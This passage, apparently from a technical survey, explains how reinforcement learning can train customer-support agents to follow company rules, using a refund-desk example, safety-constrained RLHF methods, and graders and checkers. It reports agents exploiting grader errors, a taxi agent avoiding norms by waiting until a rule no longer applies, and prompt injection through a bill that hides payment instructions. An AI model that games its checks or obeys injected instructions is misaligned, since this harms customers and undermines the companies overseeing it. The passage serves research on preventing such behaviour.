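The multiplier also becomes unsteady. Suppose the limit is 0.1%, each update uses 100 groups of 8 rollouts, and the agent is exactly at the limit. A batch of 800 conversations then contains 0.8 violations on average. About 45% of batches contain none, so the multiplier falls. The other batches contain at least one violation, a measured rate of 0.125% or more, so the multiplier rises. The developer has to average over many batches to get a usable estimate of the violation rate.

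Training with harder customers gives a stronger signal. Suppose the 1% violation rate comes entirely from the refund desk's insistent customers, and the agent gives in to a tenth of them. A group of 8 rollouts with an insistent customer then contains a violation 57% of the time, and groups with anyone else never do. If half the simulated customers were insistent, the agent would learn much faster. However, the measured rate would be 5%, so the developer would have to adjust it for the real mix of customers before comparing it with the limit. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) uses a similar method for text, sampling low-scoring outputs more often than the model would produce them so that rare failures lead to more updates.

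Rare violations are hard to rule out in testing. If the true rate is p, the probability of seeing no violation in n independent conversations is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. After n conversations without a violation, a company can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below about 3/n. Showing that it is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 conversations without a violation, or about 4,700 if one of them contains a violation. At a rate of 0.1%, a company with a million conversations a year could still have 1,000 violations.

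Tests of support agents have been much smaller. Gao and colleagues used 240 conversations, so even if they had found no violations of a rule, they would have shown only that the agent broke it less than 1.25% of the time. The true upper bound is higher, because the 240 conversations came from 80 simulated customers, and another conversation with the same customer adds less information than one with a new customer. The calculation also assumes that the violation signal catches every violation. If it misses half, the company needs twice as many conversations to establish the same bound.

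### Limits with a safety test

An agent can meet its limit in training by luck and exceed it afterwards. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, extended Safe RLHF to control this risk. Their method, HC-RLHF, sets some prompts aside before training and trains on the rest with a stricter limit:

average cost + K × standard deviation of the cost ≤ limit

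K is larger when the developer wants more confidence or has less data. The trained model then answers the set-aside prompts. A t-test turns the costs of these answers into an upper bound on the true average cost, and the developer gets the model only if the bound is within the limit. Otherwise, the result is "No Solution Found", and the developer can keep the old model. If the assumptions hold, the probability of getting a model whose true average cost exceeds the limit is at most δ, which the developer chooses.

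In 30 trials with a small model, 1,000 training prompts and δ = 10%, every model passed the test and none exceeded the limit on a large separate set of prompts. By the same reasoning as for test conversations, 30 successes put the failure rate below about 9.5%, which is just enough to support the promised 10%. The team also trained a larger model once at each of five limits, with 72,000 prompts for training and 4,000 for the safety test. HC-RLHF met all five limits, while Safe RLHF missed the two strictest. HC-RLHF was more cautious, but GPT-4 still found its answers more helpful than Safe RLHF's on 55% of 100 new prompts and less helpful on 30%.

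For a support desk with a 2% limit, a safety test on 4,000 conversations at δ = 10% would allow at most 69 violations, or about 1.7%. But this t-test assumes that the average cost follows a normal distribution, which is a poor fit for rare violations scored 0 or 1. If the sample contains no violations, the standard deviation and the upper bound are both zero, so an agent could pass after only ten conversations. HC-RLHF can also use Hoeffding's inequality, which doesn't assume a normal distribution, but it would take about 1.5 million conversations without a violation to show a rate below 0.1% with 95% confidence. The 3/n rule is accurate enough for this purpose and needs only 3,000.

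A high-confidence limit still applies only to the average, so the refund desk's agent could pass the test and give both its unauthorized refunds to customers who insist. The guarantee also covers only one test of one model. If a company kept retraining its model and retesting it on the same conversations, a version would eventually pass by luck.

### Limits on the worst conversations

Other methods limit the worst cases directly. A common measure is conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average over the worst fraction of outcomes. *Risk-Averse Finetuning of Large Language Models* (2025) uses CVaR in training to reduce rare but very undesirable outputs. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) describes how CVaR replaces the average reward over all responses to a prompt with the average over the worst ones.

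CVaR is useful when violations differ in size. Suppose one agent wrongly pays out 20 dollars in 5 of every 100 conversations, and another wrongly pays out 100 dollars in 1 of every 100. Both lose an average of 1 dollar per conversation, but their CVaR, here the average loss in the worst 1% of conversations, is 20 dollars for the first and 100 for the second. If the signal is only 0 or 1, CVaR adds nothing. When 2% of conversations contain a violation, for example, the average over the worst 5% is 0.4, which is just the violation rate divided by 5%. A limit on the probability of a bad outcome also adds nothing with such a signal, because that probability is the average. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) discusses limits of this kind as a better fit for individual requests than a limit on average cost.

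*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) compares the new model's whole range of costs with that of a reference model, usually the model before reinforcement learning. Its method, RAD, sorts each model's costs from lowest to highest and compares them level by level, for example the new model's worst 1% with the reference model's worst 1%. RAD then adds up the improvements, with a weight for each level, and uses a multiplier to enforce a chosen minimum on the total. Equal weights are closest to a limit on the average, while putting all the weight on the highest costs gives a limit on CVaR.

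The team trained a 3-billion-parameter model with several weightings and compared the results with Safe RLHF. They used the cost model from training to classify answers as safe or unsafe. For prompts from HarmBench, a separate collection of harmful requests, they used GPT-4o-mini to compare the answers.

| Training | Safe answers | Less harmful than Safe RLHF on HarmBench | More harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
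| Before reinforcement learning | 55% | 11.5% | 68.1% |
| Safe RLHF | 93% | – | – |
| RAD, equal weights | 92% | 38.0% | 39.8% |
| RAD, one high cost level | 88% | 39.6% | 31.8% |
| RAD, worst costs only (CVaR) | 97% | 28.6% | 24.9% |
| RAD, weights rising exponentially | 96% | 28.0% | 19.9% |

With equal weights, RAD did no better than Safe RLHF, so the gains seem to come from the extra weight on high costs. The gains are modest, and the results for a single cost level varied by about 10 percentage points between training runs. The CVaR version was less helpful than Safe RLHF according to the reward model, and its average cost was somewhat higher. The version with exponential weights was about as helpful as Safe RLHF.

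RAD requires a new model to improve on a reference model, so it may not keep a company within an absolute limit. If the reference model gives away a great deal, the new one can improve by the required amount and still give away too much. Because RAD adds up only the improvements, a model could also in principle get worse at some cost levels and still satisfy the requirement.

These language-model safety experiments all concerned harmful text, usually in a single answer to a single prompt. None included a customer who kept arguing for money. The guarantees apply to refunds only if two assumptions hold there too. One is that the cost model is right, because HC-RLHF and RAD control only the cost it measures. If it doesn't count an improper promise as a violation, an agent can pass every test while making such promises. *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) reduces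 this dependence by treating human ratings as the truth and calibrating the model's outputs against them. Its guarantee holds for a limited number of ratings and requires no retraining, but people have to rate enough conversations.

The other assumption is that customers' behavior stays the same. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues note that users may rephrase requests to avoid detection and that harmful prompts may become more common than they were in training. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* warns of a mismatch between the prompts used to set the multiplier and those that arrive later. At a support desk, the agent itself can cause the change, because customers who get a refund by insisting have a reason to insist next time.

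## Strict priority: rules first, satisfaction second

Penalties let an agent break a rule when the gain in satisfaction is large enough, and violation limits let it break rules until it reaches the limit. Strict priority does not allow this trade-off. It ranks agents by how few rules they break and compares satisfaction only when they tie. Mathematicians call such an ordering lexicographic because dictionaries sort words the same way, comparing second letters only when the first letters match.

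At the refund desk, the agent that grants every request ranks last because it makes 40 unauthorized refunds. The agent that follows the rules and the agent that refuses everyone make none, so satisfaction decides between them, and the rule-following agent ranks first with a score of 0.70 against 0.28.

### The axiomatic case

*Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) examines when a single reward number cannot express what someone wants. It starts from expected utility theory, in which von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that anyone whose preferences meet four conditions acts as if maximizing the average of one number. One condition, continuity, requires that if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.

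Let A be a delighted customer, B a customer who grudgingly accepts a refusal, and C an unauthorized refund. Continuity implies that the company would accept a small enough chance of C to get A instead of B. A company that would refuse any such gamble violates continuity, and no single number can represent its preferences. Hausner proved in 1954 that if the other three conditions still hold, such preferences can be represented by a list of numbers compared in order of priority.

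Hausner's theorem does not fix the length of the list. Shakerinava and colleagues add an axiom called Safety First, under which any chance of the unsafe outcome, however small, makes a gamble worse than every gamble among safe outcomes. The list then needs only two numbers, the probability of staying safe and the average utility when safe.

Strict priority gives up any amount of satisfaction to avoid even a tiny risk of breaking a rule. Suppose that 1 in 1,000 of the customers who seem entitled to a refund has invented the complaint, and the agent can't tell which. Each refund then has a 0.1% risk of being unauthorized, and refusing has none, so strict priority refuses all 60 entitled customers. A penalty weight would have to be about 700 to have the same effect, because each of these refunds adds 0.7 in satisfaction.

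Shakerinava and colleagues acknowledge that lexicographic objectives suit only goals that nobody would trade off, which may be uncommon in practice. Refunds that depend on a customer's story are a poor fit, but identity checks are a better one because the agent can always complete the check before it pays. They also note that a single reward may be enough when the environment is known and fixed. At the original refund desk, for example, any penalty weight above 0.8 gives the same behaviour as strict priority.

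Under strict priority, the best agent never needs to act at random, so two customers in the same position can get the same answer. Shakerinava and colleagues prove that under a lexicographic objective, some behaviour without randomness is best from every starting point. Under a violation limit, the best agent may have to act at random, for example by refunding each insistent customer with 20% probability, and its best behaviour can depend on the mix of customers.

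### Slack turns priority into a limit

Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022), in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, developed training algorithms for such objectives. Their definition works by elimination. From all possible behaviours, keep those that satisfy

violation rate ≤ lowest attainable violation rate + slack

and choose the one with the highest satisfaction. With more than two goals, the elimination is repeated for each goal in turn.

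The lowest violation rate an agent can reach at the refund desk is zero. With zero slack, only agents that make no unauthorized refunds remain, and the best of them has an average satisfaction of 0.70. With a slack of 2 in 100, the best remaining agent gives two unauthorized refunds to insistent customers and averages 0.716. A violation limit of 2 in 100 gave the same result, so any slack again allows the violations that strict priority was meant to rule out.

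Slack and limits differ when some violations are unavoidable. Suppose the company's rules contradict each other in 3 cases out of 100, so that every possible reply in those cases breaks one of them. A limit of 2 violations is then unreachable, and a learned multiplier would keep rising. A slack of 2 allows 2 violations beyond the unavoidable 3, which the agent can achieve. Tercan and Prabhu (2024), in *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate the difference with a journey. A limit requires arriving within 30 minutes, while slack allows a trip at most 20% longer than the fastest possible one.

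The slack must be measured from the best attainable violation rate, because comparing agents in pairs can produce a cycle. Suppose the slack is 2 and agents with more violations have happier customers. An agent with 4 violations would beat one with 2, and the agent with 2 would beat one with none, because each difference is within the slack. But the agent with none would beat the agent with 4, because that difference exceeds the slack.

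One algorithm from Skalse and colleagues trains behaviour directly, as GRPO does. It first reduces violations and records the rate it reaches, then raises satisfaction while a learned multiplier keeps violations close to that rate. In practice both steps run at once, with smaller step sizes for satisfaction so that the violation rate settles first. This is the multiplier method, except that the limit on violations is found during training. The slack, which is how far violations may exceed the recorded rate, has to stay above zero during training to satisfy Slater's condition, and it shrinks as training goes on.

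A company with several rules can add its limits in a similar way. Tercan and Prabhu suggest solving the problem with only the most important limit, then adding the next most important, until no behaviour meets them all. The company would then know which rule it has to relax, and one unreachable limit would not disrupt the rest.

Skalse and colleagues compared their algorithms with three constrained methods in simulated environments. One was a grid with unsafe squares, where a random push moved the agent a tenth of the time. The algorithms that trained behaviour directly were about as safe as two of the constrained methods and earned the most reward. Another of their algorithms, which chose actions by predicted value, was the safest of all but earned no reward, like a support agent that keeps to the rules by refusing every customer. The random pushes may explain this result, since they made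 almost any route to the goal slightly risky.

In a second environment, a busy road junction, every method had about as many collisions as a driver acting at random. The lexicographic agents still improved their reward, which Skalse and colleagues describe as failing gracefully. The same behavior would be worse at a support desk, because an agent that can't learn which refunds break the rules may treat granting and refusing them as tied on compliance, and then choose whichever satisfies the customer more.

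### Why filtering actions one at a time can fail

The algorithm that chose actions by predicted value belongs to an older family, in which the agent learns to predict the future violations and satisfaction that follow from each possible action. At every step it discards the actions with too many predicted violations and takes the remaining action with the highest predicted satisfaction. The cutoff for violations can be a fixed threshold or a set margin, called the slack, above the lowest prediction for any action.

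Slack applied at every step adds up. If the agent may accept one extra violation per decision, an insistent customer can get a new concession on each turn. Skalse and colleagues prove that the total loss on the rules stays within slack / (1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor, the weight of each step relative to the one before. With γ = 0.9, this limit is ten times the slack. Their proof that the agent reaches the strict optimum requires the slack to be smaller than the smallest gap between the values of any two actions, which a developer generally can't know in advance.

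Fixed thresholds have a different problem, which is that the predicted values cover only what is still to come, so an agent that has already given away two improper vouchers chooses its next step as if it had given none. Tercan and Prabhu credit Vamplew and colleagues with this finding and identify a second problem themselves. Their agent's first priority is to reach the exit of a maze, and its second is to avoid bad squares on the way. The exit gives a reward, which discounting makes smaller the further away the agent is. If the threshold equals the full reward, only the last step before the exit meets it, so everywhere else the agent heads for the exit and ignores the bad squares. Without discounting, every step meets the threshold because the exit remains within reach, so the agent never has to go there. A support agent whose first priority was to complete an identity check could likewise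 press on with the check regardless of the effect on the customer, or put it off forever.

Tercan and Prabhu's remedy trains behaviour directly. When an update for a lower-priority goal would damage a higher one, the method adjusts the update to prevent this. On one maze, 7 of 10 training runs produced a behaviour that succeeded 90% of the time. On another, designed like the exit example, only 4 of 10 did, so the method can work where filtering fails but is unreliable.

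### Keeping a separate count of violations

*What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* also filters actions by two learned values, one for reward and one for violations. In one example, a self-driving taxi sees a customer by the road. Stopping there would earn a reward of 100 but break a rule, and driving to a nearby parking spot at 70 km/h would earn 80 but break another. Driving to the spot at 50 km/h would earn 60, and at 30 km/h it would earn 40, both without a violation. The taxi discards the two forbidden actions and drives at 50 km/h, which has the higher reward of the two that remain.

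The thesis argues for keeping two separate values instead of combining them into one reward, because an unbounded reward can outgrow any penalty. This argument is weaker for satisfaction scores, which have a fixed range. If scores run from 0 to 1 and each violation subtracts more than 1, the combined reward ranks finished conversations by number of violations first and satisfaction second, exactly as strict priority does.

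The penalty and strict priority then differ only in how they treat the risk of a violation. With a weight of 2, a 1% chance of a violation lowers the expected reward by 0.02, so the agent will accept that risk to give an entitled customer a refund that adds 0.7. Strict priority forbids the refund if refusing it carries no risk. The penalty seems more sensible for an agent that can rarely be sure a customer's story is true.

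Multiplying by zero also works better with satisfaction scores, because they are never negative, so a violation can't raise the reward. But a second violation carries no further penalty. An agent that has promised an improper refund already has zero reward for that conversation, so it loses nothing by paying the refund too.

The thesis allows a less strict version of its method, with a tolerance for expected violations. With a tolerance of 0.3, the agent would choose an action with 0.2 expected violations and a reward of 15 over a safe action with a reward of 10. A small tolerance would also let the refund desk pay its 60 entitled customers despite the 1-in-1,000 risk.

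The experiments used a taxi on a 10-by-10 grid with three traffic rules. The strict agent earned 77 out of a possible 79 without a violation. In a version where waiting carried no penalty, it earned the maximum by waiting until evening, when a taxi running late with a passenger could ignore the speed limit. The thesis calls this norm avoidance. Strict priority doesn't discourage it, because the violation count stays at zero. An airline's agent might similarly upgrade an economy ticket to business class so that the rules let it cancel the ticket.

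### Gating the satisfaction reward

Language models have far too many possible messages for a table of values, so developers apply priority to the reward or the update instead. The simplest way is a gate, which pays the satisfaction reward only if the agent broke no rule:

reward = satisfaction × (1 if no rule was broken, otherwise 0)

Giving rules strict priority is equivalent to multiplying the satisfaction reward by zero whenever the agent breaks a rule. τ-bench's all-or-nothing score works the same way, since a wrong final database reduces the score to zero whatever else the agent did well.

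At the refund desk, an unauthorized refund now scores 0, less than the 0.5 or 0.1 for a refusal, while a permitted refund still scores 0.9. The best agent follows the rules and averages 0.70, and the developer doesn't have to choose a weight. With insistent customers, though, refusing scores only 0.1 more than giving an unauthorized refund. If they became angry enough to rate a refusal at 0, both actions would earn the same reward.

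A gate can't rank two conversations that both fail. This matters most early in training. If an agent gives in to insistent customers 90% of the time, all four rollouts in a group contain a violation 66% of the time. Every rollout in such a group scores zero, so GRPO learns nothing from it.

### Preference pairs in priority order

*SPA* (Huang, Wang and Zhang, 2026) avoids this loss by ranking responses instead of scoring them, with the aim of making a model harmless first and helpful second. The model writes several answers to a prompt, rates each for harmlessness and helpfulness, and then writes an improved answer. SPA forms pairs in which the preferred answer is more harmless, or equally harmless and more helpful, and trains the model to make that answer more likely. Applied to rule-breaking, the same ordering would place a conversation with one violation above one with two.

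On prompts from the SafeRLHF dataset, SPA training raised the harmlessness of Llama 3.1 8B from 9.62 to 9.90 and its helpfulness from 5.23 to 7.14, as rated by GPT-4o. The most harmless alternative, a blend of models trained with different weights on the two goals, also scored 9.90 for harmlessness but only 6.17 for helpfulness. SPA therefore ranks first under the ordering it uses, which puts harmlessness before helpfulness. It needed only 300 training prompts.

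A second dataset, WildGuard, gave a less convincing result:

| Llama 3.1 8B on WildGuard | Harmlessness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 8.22 | 6.09 |
| Imitating the preferred answers only | 9.79 | 3.20 |
| SPA | 8.85 | 6.22 |

Most people would choose the SPA model, but someone applying strict priority would choose the model that only imitated the preferred answers, because it is more harmless. Huang and colleagues combine the two ratings with a weighted average, which trades one off against the other instead of putting harmlessness first.

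The method might also miss the conversations that matter most at a support desk. To remove unreliable ratings, SPA keeps a prompt only if the improved answer beats every earlier answer on both goals. At the refund desk, no refusal can beat an unauthorized refund on satisfaction, so this filter would drop every prompt whose answers include an unauthorized refund. The training weights add to the problem because they grow with the difference between the two answers' total scores. If following the rules counts 1 and breaking them 0, refusing an insistent customer totals 1.1 and giving in totals 0.9, a gap of 0.2. With a customer who accepts a refusal, the gap is 0.6. Even without the filter, training would therefore put less weight on the customers for whom breaking the rules raises satisfaction most.

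### Combining advantages without reversing the priority

Yuan, Diao and colleagues (2026), in *Priority-Preserving Advantage Aggregation for Multi-Reward Policy Optimization*, apply the priority to advantages. Their method, PAPO, computes one normalized advantage for the primary goal and another for the secondary goal. If they have the same sign, or either is zero, PAPO adds them:

combined = primary + α × secondary

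If they have opposite signs, it shrinks the primary advantage instead:

combined = primary × (1 − tanh(α × |secondary| / |primary|))

α is the weight of the secondary goal. The published formula also adds a tiny constant to |primary| to avoid dividing by zero. The function tanh rises from 0 towards 1 without reaching it, so a conflicting secondary goal can weaken the primary advantage but never reverse it.

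Suppose a customer insists on a refund that the rules forbid, and the agent refuses in one rollout and gives in in another. The refusal has an advantage of +1 for the rules and −1 for satisfaction, and the refund has the opposite. Adding the two advantages with a weight of α = 1 on satisfaction gives zero for both rollouts, while α = 2 gives the refund +1 and the refusal −1. With α = 2, PAPO instead gives the refusal 1 − tanh(2) = +0.04 and the refund −0.04. It then normalizes these values back to +1 and −1, so the agent learns to refuse as strongly as it would from the rules alone.

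Yuan and colleagues tested PAPO on tasks in which a model can answer directly or call a tool such as a calculator. The primary goal was to answer correctly, and the secondary goal was to use few tools.

| Training | Correct, 8B model | Tool calls per question | Correct, 1.7B model | Tool calls per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.2% | 1.40 | 58.9% | 1.42 |
| GRPO on the sum of the rewards | 87.7% | 0.33 | 76.0% | 0.38 |
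| GDPO | 86.9% | 0.25 | 76.9% | 0.29 |
| PAPO | 89.9% | 0.33 | 81.1% | 0.44 |

PAPO had the highest accuracy with both models but made slightly more tool calls than GDPO. In these runs, GDPO normalized the two rewards separately and added their advantages with equal weights, although Yuan and colleagues present it as a gating method. The comparison is therefore a good test of PAPO's shrinking rule against plain addition, but it does not show whether PAPO outperforms a gating method.

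They also trained models that answer questions about images, putting safety first and helpfulness second. They kept the Safe RLHF-V set-up, including about 30,000 preference pairs, but replaced its learned multiplier with PAPO. They report better safety than with the multiplier, while helpfulness stayed high, both on test questions from the same dataset and on 5,040 image-and-text prompts from a separate safety benchmark. This is the closest comparison of strict priority with a violation limit, but answering a single question safely is very different from handling a customer who keeps demanding a refund.

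### Where the ordering gives way

PAPO guarantees that a rollout with a positive primary advantage ends up above one with a negative primary advantage. But GRPO reinforces whatever has a positive final advantage, and the last normalization can move a rule-breaking rollout above zero. Suppose a customer without a claim would accept a refusal. In four rollouts, the agent explains the refusal once, pays an unauthorized refund once, and twice promises a refund but then withdraws the promise, which breaks the rules and annoys the customer. With α = 1, the advantages are:

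| Rollout | Satisfaction | Rules | Satisfaction (normalized) | Combined | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explains the refusal | 0.5 | +1.73 | +0.30 | +2.03 | +1.57 |
| Pays the refund | 0.9 | −0.58 | +1.51 | −0.01 | +0.16 |
| Promises, then withdraws (each of two) | 0.1 | −0.58 | −0.90 | −1.48 | −0.87 |

The unauthorized refund stays below the refusal, as promised, but its final advantage is positive, so the update makes it more likely. Plain addition would have given it +0.61. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that advantages can change sign at this step, and attribute this to the shift in the average rather than to the secondary goal. In this example, though, the average shifts only because of satisfaction. The advantages for the rules alone already average zero, so without satisfaction the refund's advantage would have stayed at −0.58.

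The guarantee also excludes rollouts with a primary advantage of zero. If all four rollouts give in to an insistent customer, they score equally on the rules, so every primary advantage is zero and the update depends only on satisfaction. PAPO then reinforces whichever unauthorized concession pleased the customer most. With a gate, the agent would learn nothing from the same group, which is safer. Mixing in a few scripted refusals, like the demonstrations Li and Shi use, would give PAPO rule-following responses to reinforce.

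PAPO puts its updates in priority order but sets no target for the violation rate. It has no multiplier that rises while violations persist, so an agent could settle at 1 unauthorized refund in 1,000 conversations or at 1 in 20. A company that needs a particular rate would have to measure it after training or add a violation limit.

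## Where the violation signal comes from: learned graders and executable checkers

Penalties, violation limits and strict priority all need a violation signal. In the refund desk example, this signal has mostly been perfect, but a real company has to build one. It can use a learned grader, which is a model that reads the conversation and judges whether the agent broke a rule, or an executable checker, which is code that tests the agent's actions against a rule. Both make mistakes, and an agent in training can learn to exploit those mistakes.

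### Learned graders

Min, Sodhi and Ramakrishnan (2023), in *Workflow-Guided Response Generation for Task-Oriented Dialogue*, trained a grader on about 10,000 customer-service dialogues in which human agents followed company guidelines. For example, when a customer has an expired promotional code, the agent must pull up the account and check that the customer qualifies before offering a new one. The grader learned to score how well a stretch of dialogue carried out a given step by comparing dialogue from that step with dialogue from other steps. They then used this score as the reward for training a small language model in conversations with a simulated customer.

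Training raised the model's grader scores to about the level of human agents, with 0.64 for the model and 0.63 for the agents on a sample of replies. Human annotators found less improvement. They marked 35% of the trained model's replies as compliant, compared with 29% without reinforcement learning and 46% for human agents. The grader's scores correlated only weakly to moderately with the annotators' (0.21 to 0.41), and the model's replies became less varied after training. A grader that learns by comparing different steps may also detect the topic of a step without detecting whether the rules allow it. For example, it could approve a new promotional code for a customer who doesn't qualify.

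OpenAI's rule-based rewards use more specific questions. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, wanted a chatbot to refuse unsafe requests politely and answer harmless ones. They broke the rules into propositions, which are statements about an answer that are either true or false, such as "contains a short apology" or "criticizes the user's request". A grader model reads the answer and gives the probability that each proposition is true. Training then adds these probabilities to the usual helpfulness score:

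total reward = helpfulness score + w₁ × p₁ + w₂ × p₂ + …

Here p₁ is the probability of the first proposition and w₁ is its weight, which is negative for bad traits. To find the weights, the team generated answers of known quality for each prompt, such as a perfect refusal, a judgmental refusal and an answer with forbidden content. For every pair of answers, they minimized

max(0, 1 + total reward of the worse answer − total reward of the better answer)

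This loss is zero when the better answer scores at least 1 higher than the other. Each kind of request has only about 20 weights, so fitting them takes a few minutes on a laptop.

The company could use the same procedure to choose a penalty weight for the refund desk, with the single proposition "the agent gave an unauthorized refund". With an insistent customer, a refusal scores 0.1 and a refund scores 0.9 minus the penalty, so a penalty of 1.8 puts the refusal ahead by 1. The company could find this weight from ranked examples, without first working out how much a refund adds to satisfaction. The weight would stay the same if customers became angrier, but the refusal would still score higher as long as the refund's advantage in satisfaction grew by less than 1.

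Mu and colleagues compared their method with training on helpfulness alone and with training on human safety ratings. People who knew the rules well judged the answers:

| Training | Answers without unsafe content | Harmless requests not refused |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.6% | 98.1% |
| Human safety ratings | 100.0% | 84.7% |
| Rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% |

Models trained with weaker graders were about as safe as the others but refused more harmless requests. The researchers labelled 518 answers by hand, and the smallest grader agreed with their labels on 44% of propositions while the largest agreed on 94%. The 94% is probably too high, because the team had tuned the grader's instructions on the same answers.

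### What code can check

An executable checker can run before or after each tool call and consult the company's records. For the airline's cancellation rule, code can check the booking time, the flight's status and the ticket class. The checker gives the same answer every time and can report which rule the agent broke, and persuasive wording from the agent can't change the result. These are good reasons to follow Li and Shi's advice to penalize only actions that a program can check.

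But whether insurance covers a cancellation depends on the reason the customer gives. Code can't reliably judge whether a story about an illness qualifies, whether the agent has invented a procedure, or whether a customer has explicitly asked for compensation. It also misses implied promises. A search for "refund" would miss the commitment in "You won't be out of pocket for this" and wrongly flag "I can't offer you a refund". A learned grader can read such sentences in context, although the judge that scored each turn for Gao and colleagues' voucher agent gave full marks to an improper refund promise.

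*Write Once, Check Many* (Nagarajan, Panesar and colleagues, 2026) compares several ways of checking stored conversations against rules. Its accuracy measure is the probability that a conversation with a violation gets a higher suspicion score than one without, so 0.5 is chance. For rules on τ-bench that forbid a single action, such as cancelling a reservation, the best method used a script to list each tool call with its amounts and identifiers, then had a model read only that list. This scored 0.96, compared with 0.83 when the same model read the whole conversation. The comparison favours the script, because the text of half the conversations left out the tool calls. On two rules that require counting orders or adding up charges, the model did no better than chance with the list but scored 0.82 with the conversation.

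In the team's main method, a model writes a factual record of each conversation, called a ledger, and another model later checks the ledger against any new rule. Ledgers worked well for rules about actions, but on two rules that depend on what messages contain, they scored 0.13 lower than reading the full conversation. They also often omitted who had acted. In τ²-bench's telecom tasks, customers can switch roaming on themselves, but a rule forbids the agent to do it. In 14 conversations without a violation, the ledger included the customer's action but not who took it, and the checking model flagged 12 of them. It flagged none of the other 247 conversations without a violation. A reward based on such a signal would penalize the agent for something the customer did.

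### How accurate the signal has to be

The refund desk example shows how inaccurate the violation signal can be before a penalty based on it stops working. Let t be the share of unauthorized refunds that the signal flags (the detection rate), and let f be the share of permitted refunds that it flags (the false-alarm rate). Suppose for now that the errors are random and that refusals never trigger the signal.

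An unauthorized refund to an insistent customer adds 0.8 to satisfaction and costs an average of t × weight in penalties. Stopping it requires a weight above 0.8/t. A permitted refund adds 0.7 and costs an average of f × weight, so the agent keeps paying entitled customers only if the weight is below 0.7/f. The penalty weight must therefore satisfy

0.8/t < penalty weight < 0.7/f

| Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Weight must be above | Weight must be below |
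|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5% | 0.89 | 14 |
| 45% | 3% | 1.8 | 23 |
| 10% | 10% | 8 | 7 |

With the rates in the last row, no weight works. The middle row uses the rates of the largest model that Nagarajan and colleagues tested on office-task rules that combine several facts. That model missed more than half the violations, but its rates would still leave a wide range of usable weights. A suitable weight exists whenever t is more than 8/7 of f, so the signal only has to flag forbidden refunds slightly more often than permitted ones. Some graders do not meet this condition. A smaller model that Nagarajan and colleagues asked for plain yes-or-no verdicts reported a violation in 94% of checks, although most of the conversations contained none.

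A violation limit controls only the violations that the signal detects. If the limit is 2 in 100 and the signal misses half of all violations, training lets the agent commit 4 in 100. False alarms can make the agent refuse customers who are entitled to what they request, as in the earlier example.

Strict priority is far more sensitive to false alarms. At any false-alarm rate above zero, an agent that follows the rules perfectly ranks below one that refuses everyone, because refusals never trigger the signal. The agent that refuses everyone averages only 0.28. If the rate is 5%, allowing 3 flagged violations per 100 customers would let the agent pay all 60 entitled customers again.

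A gate still works with a higher rate of false alarms, but its detection rate, t, must be high. With a gate, an unauthorized refund earns an average of 0.9 × (1 − t), while refusing an insistent customer earns 0.1, so refusing is the better choice only if t is above 89%. Permitted refunds remain worthwhile until the false alarm rate reaches 78%.

These calculations change if the errors follow a pattern. Suppose the signal catches every unauthorized refund but also flags every refund on an order paid for with a gift card. Customers who paid by gift card and are entitled to a refund get it only if the weight is below 0.7, but the agent stops refunding insistent customers only if the weight is above 0.8. No weight would treat both groups correctly, even if the false-alarm rate across all customers were very low.

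### Mistakes in the code

Code makes patterned mistakes because it applies the same wrong test every time. Nagarajan and colleagues found several when they audited the scripts that labelled their τ-bench conversations:

- One rule forbade changes to a reservation that the customer had not named. The script accepted only the six-character reservation code, although customers usually describe the trip.
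- Another rule concerned airports the customer had not named. If a customer said "New York", the script counted a booking from JFK as a violation.
- A script that counted changed orders included order numbers that had merely appeared in a customer's profile.
- A script for charges and refunds above 100 dollars added up catalogue prices instead of the amounts paid.

The team dropped the first two rules as too ambiguous and rewrote the scripts for the others. They then wrote a second, independent set of scripts from the text of the rules, and comparing the two sets exposed another error. The original program matched each tool call to its result by an identification number, but most τ-bench conversations reuse these numbers, so it had paired some completed actions with unrelated results. Correcting this raised the number of violations of the spending rule from 64 to 79, which means the original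 script had detected at most 81% of them. Writing a checker twice takes little work and lets a company find such errors before it trains an agent.

### Training an agent on a checker's verdicts

*Policy-Verified Self-Training* (Yu, 2026) tested whether a checker's verdicts can teach an agent to follow written rules. The agents faced prompt injection, in which an outsider hides instructions in material the agent reads, such as a bill with an order to send money elsewhere. The tasks came from AgentDojo, a benchmark with separate sets for banking, travel and office work. Yu and colleagues wrote a page of security rules for each set and turned them into code with help from a language model. One banking rule blocks a payment unless the user has named the recipient or the recipient already appears in the account history. The checker tracks where each piece of text came from, so a hidden instruction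 can't count as a request from the user.

The agent, the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B, first made 2,351 attempts at the training tasks. Yu fine-tuned it on 158 attempts that completed the task without breaking a rule, then trained it with direct preference optimization on 113 pairs of attempts. In each pair, the preferred attempt succeeded without breaking a rule, and the rejected attempt broke a rule on the same task. Yu cut off the rejected attempt right after the forbidden tool call to concentrate the training signal there. The method needs no penalty weight because it uses only whether an attempt succeeded and whether it broke a rule.

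To find out whether the checker's verdicts caused the improvement, Yu also trained versions with other kinds of rejected attempts. All were tested on new tasks with the same kind of attack:

| Training | Attempts with a violation | Successful attacks | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.2% | 12.4% | 35.5% |
| Fine-tuning on compliant successes | 28.8% | 5.5% | 40.2% |
| Then pairs that reject attempts with a violation | 10.3% | 0.5% | 39.9% |
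| Then pairs that reject any failed attempt | 20.2% | 1.2% | 45.1% |
| Then pairs that reject failures without a violation | 31.9% | 6.5% | 41.0% |
| Then pairs that reject successful attacks | 22.0% | 0.4% | 40.2% |

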